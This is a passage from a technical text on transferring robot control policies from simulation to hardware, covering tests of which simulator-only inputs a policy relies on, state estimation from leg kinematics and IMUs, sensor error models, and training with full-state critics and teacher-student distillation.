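Gradient scores measure how each input affects the command at one step, but not the later effects of that command. With the biased accelerometer, the error in the cart's command after the first hundredth of a second is 0.002 m/s². Anyone relying on a single-step test would dismiss an error that small, but a minute later the cart is almost three metres off target.

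Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, tested a policy on 30 simulated robot-arm tasks by replacing some of its inputs. The policy reads two camera views, the arm's own state and a written instruction. They divided one successful run of each task into three to six phases, then reran the task from the start, replacing selected inputs during selected phases. Each replacement changed how the arm moved, and the policy then received new images of the altered scene, so errors could build up or fade as they would in real use.

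Four inputs and five phases give 20 blocks to keep or replace, and testing all of the roughly one million combinations would take far too long. Kim and Park instead approximated Shapley values by sampling 128 random orders in which to add the blocks, which needs 2,688 runs for 20 blocks.

The researchers compared methods by removing the input blocks that each ranked highest and measuring the loss of success, with higher scores for larger losses. Their method scored 0.810, a single-step test of how much the action changed scored 0.670, and a random ranking scored 0.278. Removing one block at a time and rerunning the task scored 0.780, which isn't clearly worse than the full method. Most of the gain over the single-step test apparently comes from rerunning the task, so an engineer with little computing time could start by removing one block at a time.

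This analysis also showed overlap between inputs. Among pairs of blocks that seemed redundant, the later block added an average of 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier block was intact and 0.082 when the earlier block was missing. Kim and Park also repeated the analysis with grey images, blurred images and noise in place of average images. The rankings mostly agreed, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, but the sizes of the scores depended on the replacement. A statement such as "this input accounts for 30% of the policy's success" therefore means little unless it specifies what replaced the input.

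### Retraining without the input

None of these tests can show what a different policy would have achieved. In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) trained simulated ANYmal robots to cross an obstacle course, each time with one type of input set to zero throughout training. They expected a policy trained with all inputs to finish the course in 87% to 100% of its runs.

| Input missing during training | Runs that finished the course |
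|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0% |
| Linear velocity of the trunk | 10% |
| Previous action | 19% |
| Roll and pitch | 75% |
| Joint velocities | 77% |
| Angular velocity of the trunk | 82% |
| Foot contact | 86% |

A failed retraining shows only that one training method, run for a certain time, didn't find a good policy. The 10% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a legged robot needs to know its velocity. *SCDP* (2026) reports humanoid policies without velocity feedback that matched a policy with simulator-only signals, but success fell to 1.4% without one part of the training method. The robots and tasks differ, so these results don't contradict the 10%, but they show that a weakness in training can easily look like a need for a sensor. A successful retraining is much more conclusive, because one working policy proves that the task is possible without the input.

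Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Blind Dexterity* that the IMU, an input almost every walking policy uses, is useful for walking but not necessary. They trained a G1 humanoid to walk without it. In simulated tests with pushes, the robot stayed up in 90.4% of runs, against 96.1% with the IMU, and its average speed error rose from 0.34 to 0.39 m/s. The real robot also walked and recovered from pushes without the IMU. The policy still received joint encoder readings and its previous command, and the gap between a joint's commanded and measured angles indicates how much load the joint carries.

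How much a controller needs an input also depends on the task. In *MARG* (2025), a legged robot trained without body velocity stalled on terrain with gaps. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes controllers for increasing or reducing drag. Flow measurements consistently helped controllers increase drag, but controllers could learn to reduce it well even without them, though less reliably.

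Retraining a policy without an input is weak evidence of whether the policy already on the robot relies on it. Beechey and colleagues note that training on fewer inputs is a new learning problem, whose solution may behave differently. Even if a G1 policy retrained without velocity walks well, the old one may still fall over when its velocity input is set to zero.

### Rare dependence

An input that matters only occasionally may barely change a policy's average score. Suppose a policy needs its upper camera to handle high obstacles, encounters one in every 50 runs on average, and always fails there without the camera. Removing the camera lowers its success rate by only two percentage points, and there is a 13% chance that 100 test runs without it will include no such failure. Running all 100 tests on high obstacles would reveal the dependence, because the policy would fail every one without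 the camera.

The most important input can also change within a run, as it did from one phase to the next in 25 of Kim and Park's 30 tasks. In Yu and colleagues' policy for getting up, gravity mattered most while the robot was rolling over, and joint angles mattered most while it stood up. Bhatt and colleagues also trained a walking policy with neither the IMU nor the previous command. It survived 89.1% of the simulated runs with pushes, almost as many as the policy that lacked only the IMU. But when they gave both policies the same hard shove while the robot was standing, only the one with the previous command recovered. Engineers should therefore report test results separately for each terrain, phase and disturbance, including those they expect to be rare.

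The audit of the G1 policy has already identified the 45 inputs, out of 123, that the robot can't supply properly. The most useful experiment therefore replaces all 45 at once with the values that the deployed software would send, and runs the policy through starts, turns, pushes and stops. If the robot falls, restoring the inputs one group at a time, beginning with the three velocities, would show which ones need a real source or a new policy. This avoids testing every pair of the 123 inputs, which would take 7,503 experiments and still miss dependence on groups of three.

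## Can a real sensor or an estimator replace the simulator's signal?

Suppose the experiment shows that the G1 falls whenever its three velocity inputs are zero. No device on the robot measures the trunk's velocity, but readings from its other sensors may still determine it, just as successive position readings determine the cart's velocity. An engineer can check this with a test from control theory before writing an estimator.

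### A test for whether the sensors are enough

A machine's state is observable if software that knows the commands could, in principle, work out the state from the sensor readings. Take a linear machine with n state variables, collected in z:

$$z' = Az + Bu, \qquad y = Cz$$

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B the effect of the command u, and C what the sensors read. The readings give Cz. Their rate of change gives CAz, once the software has subtracted the known effect of the command. The next rate of change gives CA²z, and so on. Stacking these matrices gives

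$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent quantities that the readings reveal. If it equals n, the state is observable.

The cart has two state variables, position and velocity. With a position sensor C is (1 0), and with a velocity sensor it is (0 1):

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O}_{\text{position}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O}_{\text{velocity}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

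Position readings give rank 2, so they determine the velocity as well. Velocity readings give rank 1 and cannot determine the position, because two carts that travel one metre apart at the same speed always produce identical readings. An accelerometer alone gives rank 0, because the acceleration of a frictionless cart equals the command, which the software already has.

The test also works for a sensor's own faults, such as the accelerometer's constant bias, which we can treat as a third state variable. With a position sensor, the rank is 3, so the software can estimate the bias and subtract it. The cart that drifted almost three metres in a minute had a correct position sensor, and a better estimator would have used it to find the bias. With a velocity sensor instead, the rank is 2, and the bias and velocity are observable but the position still isn't.

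### What the legs add to an IMU

A walking robot's feet give it something close to a velocity sensor. While a foot stays put on the ground, any motion of the foot relative to the trunk is really motion of the trunk. If s is the foot's position relative to the trunk, ω the trunk's angular velocity and q the joint angles, the trunk's velocity is

$$v = -\big(\omega \times s + J(q)\,\dot q\big)$$

The encoders supply q and its rate of change, the gyroscope supplies ω, and the robot's geometry gives s and J, the matrix that converts joint speeds into foot speed. If the trunk isn't turning and the foot moves backwards relative to it at 0.5 m/s, the trunk is moving forwards at 0.5 m/s.

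*State Estimation for Legged Robots* (Bloesch, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) combines leg geometry and an IMU in a Kalman filter for StarlETH, a four-legged robot. The filter predicts the trunk's motion from the IMU and stores an estimated position for each foot. The encoders measure where each standing foot is relative to the trunk, and the filter uses any difference between the measured and predicted positions to correct its estimates. When a foot lifts off, the filter treats its stored position as unknown until it lands again.

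They applied a nonlinear version of the rank test. With at least one foot on the ground, the sensors generally determine everything except the three coordinates of absolute position and the heading. If someone moved the robot and its footholds a metre to the east, or turned them all together to face another way, every reading would stay the same. Most walking policies use the velocity along the robot's own axes, which is observable, unlike the velocity towards the north.

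If the robot doesn't rotate, however, the filter can't distinguish a tilt from an accelerometer bias. Bloesch and colleagues therefore made it possible to switch off bias estimation while the robot is running.

The real StarlETH robot walked about one metre in 60 seconds while people pushed and tilted it. Its velocity estimates had errors between 0.011 and 0.015 m/s, and its position estimate drifted by up to about 10% of the distance. The velocity errors must have mostly cancelled, since a constant error of 0.015 m/s would have added up to 0.9 metres. Part of the drift occurred because a shank was slightly longer than in the filter's model, which made the estimated distance too short.

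A policy that reads absolute position will follow this drift. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a G1 to perform a Japanese festival dance while trying to hold a reference position. After 9.7 minutes, the robot finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. Shehata attributes this to slow drift in the estimated position and to a few centimetres lost each time the robot regained its balance. The displacement averages 2.6 millimetres per second, which would hardly show in a test of velocity accuracy.

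### When a foot slips

The leg equation assumes that the foot is stationary. If it slides at velocity v_slip, the estimate is wrong by exactly that much:

$$\hat v = v - v_{\text{slip}}$$

A foot that slides backwards at 0.3 m/s makes the robot seem 0.3 m/s faster than it is. A policy that tries to hold a commanded speed would then slow down, even if the robot is already too slow.

In *State Estimation for Legged Robots on Unstable and Slippery Terrain*, Bloesch, Gehring and colleagues (2013) dealt with this by discarding readings from feet that seemed to slip. Their filter compares the velocity implied by each standing foot with its own prediction. If the difference is r and its expected covariance is S, the filter ignores the foot when

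$$r^{\top} S^{-1} r > 16.27$$

The threshold rejects one good reading in a thousand. StarlETH trotted over three metres of loose wooden planks in about 15 seconds, and the filter detected a slip in which one plank moved about 10 cm. Velocity errors were between 0.035 and 0.055 m/s, roughly half those of the 2012 filter on the same data. Much of the remaining error came from the motion-capture system used as the reference.

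A slow slip can stay below the threshold. If all the feet slip at once, only the IMU is left to estimate velocity. With a constant tilt error of half a degree, about what the 2012 filter achieved, that estimate would be off by 0.1 m/s after a little over a second.

Extra sensors can help. *Legged Robot State Estimation in Slippery Environments Using Invariant Extended Kalman Filter* (2021) adds velocity readings from a tracking camera and reports errors of 0.05 to 0.07 m/s under heavy slipping. Absolute position and heading remain unobservable because the added readings are only velocities. *DogLegs* (2025) puts extra IMUs on the legs.

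*Simultaneous Calibration of Noise Covariance and Kinematics for State Estimation* (2025) describes a filter that receives its contact flag as an external input and assumes that a flagged foot is on the ground and not slipping. An audit therefore has to trace the source of that flag too.

### Estimators that learn in the simulator

An engineer can train a neural network to estimate velocity instead of writing equations for contact. Ji, Mun and colleagues did this for the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022). The network reads the IMU's orientation and angular velocity, the joint readings and their recent history, and recent commands. It outputs the trunk's velocity, the height of each foot and the probability that each foot is touching the ground. The simulator's exact values serve only as training targets.

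The policy and the estimator train together, so the policy always receives estimates with errors in them. If slipping makes the estimate unreliable, the policy can learn to move more cautiously. Ji and colleagues also tried training the policy on exact values first and the estimator afterwards. In simulation, this raised the forward velocity error from 0.024 m/s to 0.060 m/s. They suggest that a policy trained with its estimator learns to avoid situations in which the estimates are poor.

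| Velocity error of the network | Simulation | Real robot, normal ground | Real robot, slippery plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.024 m/s | 0.107 m/s | 0.121 m/s |
| Sideways | 0.020 m/s | 0.079 m/s | 0.085 m/s |

The errors on the real robot are about four to five times as large as in simulation. Simulator inaccuracy doesn't explain all of this difference, because the simulated figures cover only steady motion, while the real robot started each test from a standstill with a sudden command.

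On the real robot, the network recognised foot contact about 0.04 seconds late. Ji and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the give in the robot's chain drive and rubber feet, which the simulator didn't reproduce. A test in simulation couldn't have revealed the delay, because the simulated feet behave as they did in training.

A conventional Kalman filter ran alongside the network on the real robot and was more accurate in three of the table's four hardware tests. Yet the policy trained with the network ran at 3.33 m/s on normal ground, while a policy trained on exact velocity and then given the Kalman filter's estimate reached only 2.18 m/s. An estimator used during a policy's training apparently can be more useful than a more accurate one added afterward. A third policy, with no velocity estimate, reached 3.20 m/s, so most of the gain in speed came from not depending on an estimate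 that was absent from training. The network's estimate did help the robot follow commands more closely, particularly sideways.

Researchers still use this method. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) trains its estimator on velocity v and foot contact c together, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat v - v \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat c - c \rVert^2$$

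*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned velocity estimator on a Unitree Go2 whose legs may fail. When both hind legs fail, the robot drags its body along the ground, and equations that assume firmly planted feet no longer apply. The paper's tests compare control policies, however, so they don't show how accurate the velocity estimate is in that situation.

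A learned estimator can also stop working after the policy is retrained, because the new policy moves differently. *PRIMO* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a humanoid's walking policy and found that estimators trained on one version's movements did worse on the other. It also tested an estimator trained on data from neither version, in which a simulated robot copied people standing, walking, running and turning. Compared with training on the other version's movements, this cut errors by 87% to 95% in simulation. These are errors in the estimated path, which accumulates small velocity errors at every step. The provenance record should therefore include which version of the policy produced the estimator's training data.

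Han and colleagues' estimator itself relies on the robot's tilt, which it uses to subtract gravity. In training, the tilt is the simulator's exact value, but on the robot it comes from the IMU's software, which the manufacturer rates as accurate to 0.2 degrees. The estimator adds up acceleration over only a twentieth of a second at a time, so a 0.2-degree error contributes less than 0.002 m/s. The change of source is probably harmless here.

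### Teaching the estimator about the real robot

If simulated readings are the problem, the obvious remedy is to train on real ones. This normally requires motion capture or a laser scanner to supply the correct velocities. *AirLeg* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a camera, which many robots already carry.

The network first trains on about 80 hours of simulated data. The robot then walks around for half an hour while recording data from its camera and other sensors. An optimiser builds a three-dimensional map of visible points and uses the network's velocity estimates to help correct it. The map then provides a training signal for the network. If the network's velocities are right, the predicted positions of the mapped points in each new image should match their observed positions. Training reduces the mismatch by adjusting a small part of the network.

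On a Unitree Go2, the complete system drifted by about 0.6% of the distance travelled. It used a camera while running, so this figure doesn't measure how accurate the network would be in the dark. The figure also isn't comparable with StarlETH's 10%, which came from a very short, slow walk without a camera.

### A velocity supplied by the manufacturer

Owners of some robots can skip most of this work. In NVIDIA's *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, a guide to training a walking policy for Spot, the deployment program computes the same inputs as in simulation from Spot's State API, Boston Dynamics' interface for reading what the robot is doing. Spot's built-in estimator supplies the trunk's velocity, as in Miller and colleagues' work, so that input already has a source.

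A built-in estimator may be unsuitable for a learned policy. The Mini Cheetah came with one that required the stepping pattern in advance. Ji and colleagues' policy changed its stepping pattern with speed, so they had to replace the part of the estimator that detected contact. A robot's owner should check what the manufacturer's estimator assumes about the gait and measure its errors with the new policy running.

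### A touch sensor in place of simulated contact

A simulator can easily report contact because it has the exact shape and position of every object and the force on each fingertip. Some real touch sensors film a soft pad from the inside as it presses against something. The image depends on the pad's material, the lighting and the camera, and each design needs its own simulation.

*Tactile Sim2Real without Tactile Simulation via Bottlenecked Latent Reconstruction* (Yang, Wi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a policy without simulating the touch sensor. The policy learns from the simulator's contact data, and a network later translates the real sensor's images into the same form.

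To train the translator, a robot presses and slides its fingers at random against an object fixed in a known position, in 4,096 simulated episodes and 256 real ones, which take about 40 minutes. The object is in the same place in both, so when the real and simulated hands have similar positions at two successive moments, their contacts are similar too. Software therefore pairs each real image with the simulated contacts from the closest hand positions. One network then learns to turn simulated contact data into sensor data, and another learns the reverse.

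The real sensor conveys less than the simulator does, so the policy needs a second, shorter round of training. In this round, each piece of simulated contact data p, in compressed form, goes through both networks before the policy reads it:

$$\hat p = f_{\text{sensor} \to \text{sim}}\big(f_{\text{sim} \to \text{sensor}}(p)\big)$$

The round trip removes details the real sensor can't detect and adds the translators' errors. The policy therefore trains on roughly the input it will receive on the robot, where only the second translation is needed.

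Yang and colleagues tested two tasks on a real arm, with 40 trials for each entry.

| Training method | GelSight Mini, peg | GelSight Mini, gear | DIGIT, peg | DIGIT, gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and second round | 92.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Translation only | 85.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Physics-based simulation of the touch sensor | 77.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Over all four columns, the full method succeeded in 147 of 160 trials and the simulated touch sensor in 126. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, though success also varied by several points between training runs in simulation. The simulated sensor was calibrated with a 3D-printed ball that wasn't perfectly smooth, so more careful calibration might narrow the gap.

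The simulated tests better isolate the loss from changing sensors, because nothing else about the machine changes. When threading a nut onto a bolt, the policy succeeded in 93% of attempts with exact contact data. With translated data and no further training, it succeeded in 48%, a swap loss of 45 points. After the second round of training it reached 76%, leaving a loss of about 17 points. For the peg and gear tasks, less than two points of loss remained. Policies trained for the three tasks without any touch input succeeded in only 32% to 49% of attempts.

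Yang and colleagues didn't try the nut on real hardware. They suspect that random pressing produces too few of the contacts that matter in such a precise task. The method also requires data from the object the robot will handle, so a new part may require another 40 minutes of pressing.

### Errors in a real reading

Even a good sensor differs from the simulator's version of it. A simple model covers many of the differences:

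$$\tilde y_k = \operatorname{clip}\big(M\,y(t_k - d) + b_k + n_k\big), \qquad b_{k+1} = b_k + w_k$$

The true value y arrives after a delay d. The matrix M contains scale and orientation errors, b is a bias that drifts in small random steps w, and n is noise drawn anew for each reading. The clip function limits the result to the sensor's range. Training software can apply each of these faults to the simulated inputs, and a recording from the machine shows how large each fault should be.

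| Fault | In training | In a recording from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Add a new random error at every reading | Measure the spread while the machine stands still |
| Bias | Choose an offset for each run and let it wander | Compare readings at rest over hours and on different days |
| Delay | Supply a reading from several steps earlier | Find the time shift that best matches a faster reference |
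| Update rate | Repeat each reading until the next is due | Look at the intervals between time stamps |
| Range | Cut off values at the sensor's limits | Look for flat peaks during impacts and fast turns |
| Calibration | Multiply by a factor close to one, and vary leg lengths | Plot the reading against a reference and measure the slope |
| Reference frame | Rotate the axes slightly and shift the mounting point | Move the machine along one axis at a time and see which numbers change |
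| Dropout | Remove readings in bursts and insert the placeholder used in service | Look for gaps between time stamps |
| Freezing | Repeat an old value for a random time | Look for identical values while the machine moves |

Several differences between the simulator's signal and the real one are easy to underestimate. If an accelerometer can read up to 4 g and a footfall produces 6 g for five milliseconds, the sensor misses about 0.1 m/s of velocity change in that step. If the simulator reports the velocity of a point 10 cm away from the point used by the real estimator, the two velocities differ by 0.2 m/s whenever the robot turns at 2 radians per second.

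Signals expressed in different frames can also differ in sign, which is easy to miss. The 2013 StarlETH filter stores the *negative* of the trunk's velocity because this simplifies its equations. Connecting that variable directly to a policy's velocity input would reverse the reading, the same error that sent the cart 7.4 metres past its target.

Noise settings from another project are a poor guide. Ji and colleagues added errors of up to 0.5 radians per second to the joint velocities, partly because the real robot sometimes missed an update. Xu and colleagues used 0.03 radians per second for their estimator, about a tenth as much or less. Each setting may suit its own robot, but finding out which is closer for another robot requires a recording from that robot.

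### Errors that last

Because slow drift does more harm than rapid noise, an error model also has to reproduce how long errors last. A common one gives an error e a typical size σ and a memory of τ seconds:

$$e_{k+1} = \rho\, e_k + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; n_k, \qquad \rho = e^{-h/\tau}$$

where h is the time between readings and n is random with a standard deviation of one. Take a velocity error of 0.1 m/s, about what Ji and colleagues' network had on the real robot. On the cart, an error with a memory of 10 milliseconds moves it by about 1 cm on average, while one with a memory of five seconds moves it by about 9 cm.

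Shehata's dancing robot gives some evidence that training with estimator drift matters on hardware. One version of the policy was trained with ordinary noise, and the next was also trained with drift in the estimated position. In simulation, the second version's reward was lower, at 35.4 compared with 40.3, and it strayed more than half a metre from the reference position because it had learned to rely less on the position estimate. On the real robot, the first version finished the dance only on a foam mat with someone steadying it, while the second danced unsupported on a hard floor for 22 seconds before falling.

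The comparison isn't well controlled, because the floors differed and the second version had also trained for longer. Later versions trained without the drift by mistake, and still completed the whole dance once Shehata had made the choreography easier. But they had started from the drift-trained network, so they may have kept some of its behavior.

### Checking the error model on the machine

For an IMU, the first recording needs no motion at all. Bloesch and colleagues recommend the Allan variance, which an engineer computes from a long recording of the sensor at rest. The software divides the recording into blocks of length T, averages each block, and compares neighbouring averages:

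$$\sigma_A^2(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\langle (\bar y_{k+1} - \bar y_k)^2 \big\rangle$$

As the blocks get longer, rapid noise contributes less because it averages out, while a wandering bias contributes more because it changes more from one block to the next. A plot against the block length T separates the two and gives a value for each.

The second recording should be made while the machine is doing its job, ideally with motion capture as a reference, because a sensor at rest isn't exposed to footfalls, hot motors or slipping. Subtracting the reference from the estimate gives the error at every moment. The engineer can then compare the error's size, how long it persists and its worst bursts with those of the simulated errors. If the real errors regularly fall outside the range covered in training, the error model needs changing.

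A team can also use the recorded errors more directly. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) trains a network on hardware data to predict the error of a legged robot's velocity estimate, then uses the predictions to disturb the policy's inputs in simulation. This captures errors that depend on the movement, such as a jolt at every step, which independent random noise would miss.

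The slip test offers a partial check when no reference is available. If the filter's noise settings are right, about one good reading in a thousand exceeds the threshold. If 5% exceed it while the robot walks on a dry, firm floor, the cause is probably noise settings that are too low or incorrect leg lengths, rather than frequent slipping.

### When a reading stops in service

A sensor can pass all these checks and then fail during a run. A missing reading is usually easy to notice, but a frozen one is more dangerous because it still looks valid, and a filter that doesn't check its age will keep using it. The last digits of real readings almost always vary, so software can treat a long run of identical values as a fault. A timestamp from the device is better evidence of whether a reading is current, as long as the driver doesn't put a new timestamp on old data.

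An estimator can cover a short gap. During a running stride with all four feet in the air for 0.2 seconds, StarlETH's filter would have to rely on the IMU alone. A bias of 0.05 m/s² adds only 0.01 m/s in that time, and the legs correct the estimate on landing. If the policy can tolerate a velocity error of e_max and the leftover acceleration error is b, the estimator can run without correction for about

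$$t_{\max} = \frac{e_{\max}}{b}$$

For a limit of 0.1 m/s and the same bias, that is two seconds.

What happens after a sensor fails depends on the robot's other sensors. If a camera fails in the dark, leg readings can keep a walking robot's velocity estimate usable, though its position estimate will drift. Wu and colleagues' drone has no leg readings to use when its camera loses sight of the gap.

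To set the limits, an engineer can remove or freeze the input in simulation for longer and longer periods, at different points in the movement, until the policy fails. The longest period without a failure should comfortably exceed the longest gap in the hardware recordings. The provenance record must then state what the robot does during longer gaps. A robot arm can often stop, and a wheeled robot can brake. A walking robot falls over if it cuts its motors, so it needs a way to stand or sit down that doesn't depend on the missing input.

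## Can a controller be trained so that it never needs the simulator-only signal?

A signal that the policy never reads needs no sensor, estimator or plan for dropouts. The simplest approach is to delete the signal and train again, but training may then be slower or fail, as it did for the Go2 and for Gagné-Labelle and colleagues' robots. Engineers therefore often keep the signal during training but give it only to a critic or a teacher.

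### A critic that sees the full state

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained a policy to move a block with a robot arm, using only images from a depth camera. Their critic Q predicts the total future reward after action a in state s, while the policy π reads only the image o. Training lowers two quantities:

$$L_Q = \big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(o'))\big)^2, \qquad L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, \pi(o))\big]$$

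Here s′ and o′ are the state and image one step later. Lowering L_Q makes the critic's predictions consistent from one step to the next, and lowering L_π moves the policy towards actions with a higher predicted reward. The exact state appears in both formulas, but π never takes it as input. The state lets the critic predict reward from a few exact numbers instead of 40,000 pixel values.

Pinto and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm without any training on real images.

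| Training method | Pick up | Push forward | Move to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reads the full state | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Critic reads images | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Student copies a full-state teacher | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Full-state critic, simulated images not varied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Fifteen successes against none is convincing, even with only five trials per task. But as *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out, each image gave an almost complete view of the workspace. The results therefore show that a full-state critic makes it easier to learn from images, but not that it helps a policy cope with missing information.

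Full-state critics are now common in work on walking robots. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (Poddar, McCrory and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree H1-2 humanoid that gets up after a fall. Its policy receives angular velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, and its own previous action. The critic also receives the motion of the centre of mass, the robot's momentum and the point where it would have to step to stop falling. These are hard to estimate on a falling robot because the software can't determine which ground contacts are reliable.

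The robot got up in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials and in all ten hardware trials, although in three of the hardware trials its joints oscillated afterwards and the operators intervened. A reduced version trained without the critic's extra inputs stayed on the ground. Its training also lacked some of the rewards and the gradual increase in difficulty, so the failure can't be attributed to the missing inputs alone.

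### A teacher and a student

Driving researchers often call training a student to copy a teacher "learning by cheating", after a 2019 paper of that title by Dian Chen and colleagues. The teacher plans from exact information such as the map layout, and the student learns to reproduce its actions from sensors such as cameras (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, *LEAD*, 2025).

Joonho Lee and colleagues applied the idea to a four-legged robot in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020). According to Shi's Stanford course lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, the teacher had access to almost everything in the simulator, including contacts, terrain, friction and outside forces. The student had only a history of readings from the robot's own body.

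A student can copy either the teacher's actions or an intermediate result. *RMA* (2021), by Kumar and colleagues, takes the latter approach. Part of the teacher's network compresses the simulator-only signals p into a short list of numbers, and the student learns to predict that list from its recent history h. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, give the two objectives in roughly this form:

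$$L_{\text{action}} = \lVert \pi_T(p) - \pi_S(h) \rVert, \qquad L_{\text{list}} = \lVert E_T(p) - E_S(h) \rVert$$

The subscripts stand for teacher and student, and E is the part of the network that produces the list. During this stage the student usually controls the simulated robot, while the teacher supplies the correct output for each situation the student reaches. This procedure, called DAgger, matters because a student trained only on the teacher's runs wouldn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

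For some machines, copying loses nothing. Suppose the teacher is an LQR controller that reads the full state of a linear machine with Gaussian noise. A student that minimises the squared difference from the teacher's command ends up with the teacher's average command given the student's history. Since the teacher multiplies the state by fixed gains K,

$$u_{\text{student}} = -K\,\mathbb{E}[\text{state} \mid h]$$

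This is the LQG controller, which is optimal here but, as Doyle showed, has no guaranteed margins.

Copying works here because a linear machine's commands don't affect how accurately software can estimate its state, so no command is worth giving just to gain information. Many robots, however, can improve their estimates by turning a camera, touching an object or walking round a corner.

### Two doors and a sign

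Suppose that opening one of two doors gives a reward of 1 and opening the other gives −1, and that the simulator swaps them at random between runs. A sign shows which door gives the positive reward, but reading it reduces the total reward by 0.1.

The teacher gets the answer from the simulator, so it opens the correct door at once and always scores 1. All runs look the same to the student at the start, but the teacher goes left in half of them and right in the other half. The best the student can do to imitate this is choose a door at random, with equal odds, which scores 0 on average. Reading the sign first would score 0.9, but the teacher never demonstrates it.

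More demonstrations or a larger network wouldn't help, and DAgger doesn't solve the problem either. If the student happened to read the sign, the teacher's answers would show it which door to open next. But at the start, the teacher always tells the student to open a door rather than read the sign.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general rule. A student that can represent any policy on its inputs, and that copies perfectly, learns

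$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big]$$

The student averages the teacher's behaviour over all states that give it the same observations. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

In one of their examples, an agent walks along a line of squares with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end has the goal and heads straight there. A student that sees only one square ahead learns to imitate the teacher by walking randomly until it sees an end. If each end is ten squares from the start, the student needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Picking a direction and turning back if the goal isn't there takes an average of 19.

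He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, give an upper limit on the loss:

$$|Q_{\text{teacher}} - Q_{\text{student}}| \le \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here r_max is the largest reward in one step, and ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that teacher and student give to any set of actions. If the two read the same inputs, enough training can in theory bring ε close to zero. If they read different inputs, ε may stay large, and in the two-door example it is one half. The limit is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the formula is useful only if ε is below about 0.005.

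He and colleagues also examine a policy that predicts the missing signal from its history. The unavoidable part of its loss is small if the history almost determines the signal, or if the signal hardly matters once the history is known. Friction may meet the first condition after a few slips, but a signal that tells the policy which door has the reward meets neither condition until someone reads the sign.

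### Copying only what the student can know

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, called ADVISOR, decides separately for each situation whether the student should copy the teacher or learn from reward. A helper network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's inputs. If d is the distance between its prediction and the teacher's actual choice, the training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,L_{\text{copy}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{reward}}\,\big], \qquad w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

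At the two doors, the helper can predict the teacher's choice no better than 50–50, which gives d = ln 2 with the paper's distance measure. With α = 10, the imitation weight w is about 0.001, so the student learns almost entirely from reward. Once the student has read the sign, the helper can predict the teacher exactly, so w is 1 and the student copies the teacher.

The test closest to the two doors is Poisoned Doors. Opening one door requires a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which one gives 2. A student that copies the teacher opens one of these other doors at random. With four doors in total, its average reward should be −0.67.

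| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Copying the teacher | −0.59 |
| Reward alone | 0 |
| Copying combined with reward | −0.17 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

No controller that lacks the teacher's information can average a reward above 1. Training the student to imitate the teacher and then training it on reward works badly here, because the student must unlearn its guessing and then find the code by chance.

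Weihs and colleagues designed that task to expose the problem, so the size of the gain isn't typical. When a robot had to reach a given position in a simulated home, it succeeded in 88% of runs if trained with ADVISOR, 79% if trained on reward alone, and 77% if trained by copying. When it had to find a named object instead, training on reward alone did slightly better than ADVISOR, at 32% against 30%.

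### What the critic has to read

Could a full-state critic solve the two-door task without a teacher? It depends on what else the critic reads. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* examines a critic V that reads only the state. The policy learns from the difference

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which is positive if an action turned out better than expected. Let s record only which door pays, and set γ to 1. Reading the sign doesn't change s, so V(s′) and V(s) cancel and δ is always −0.1. Training would discourage reading, however useful it was.

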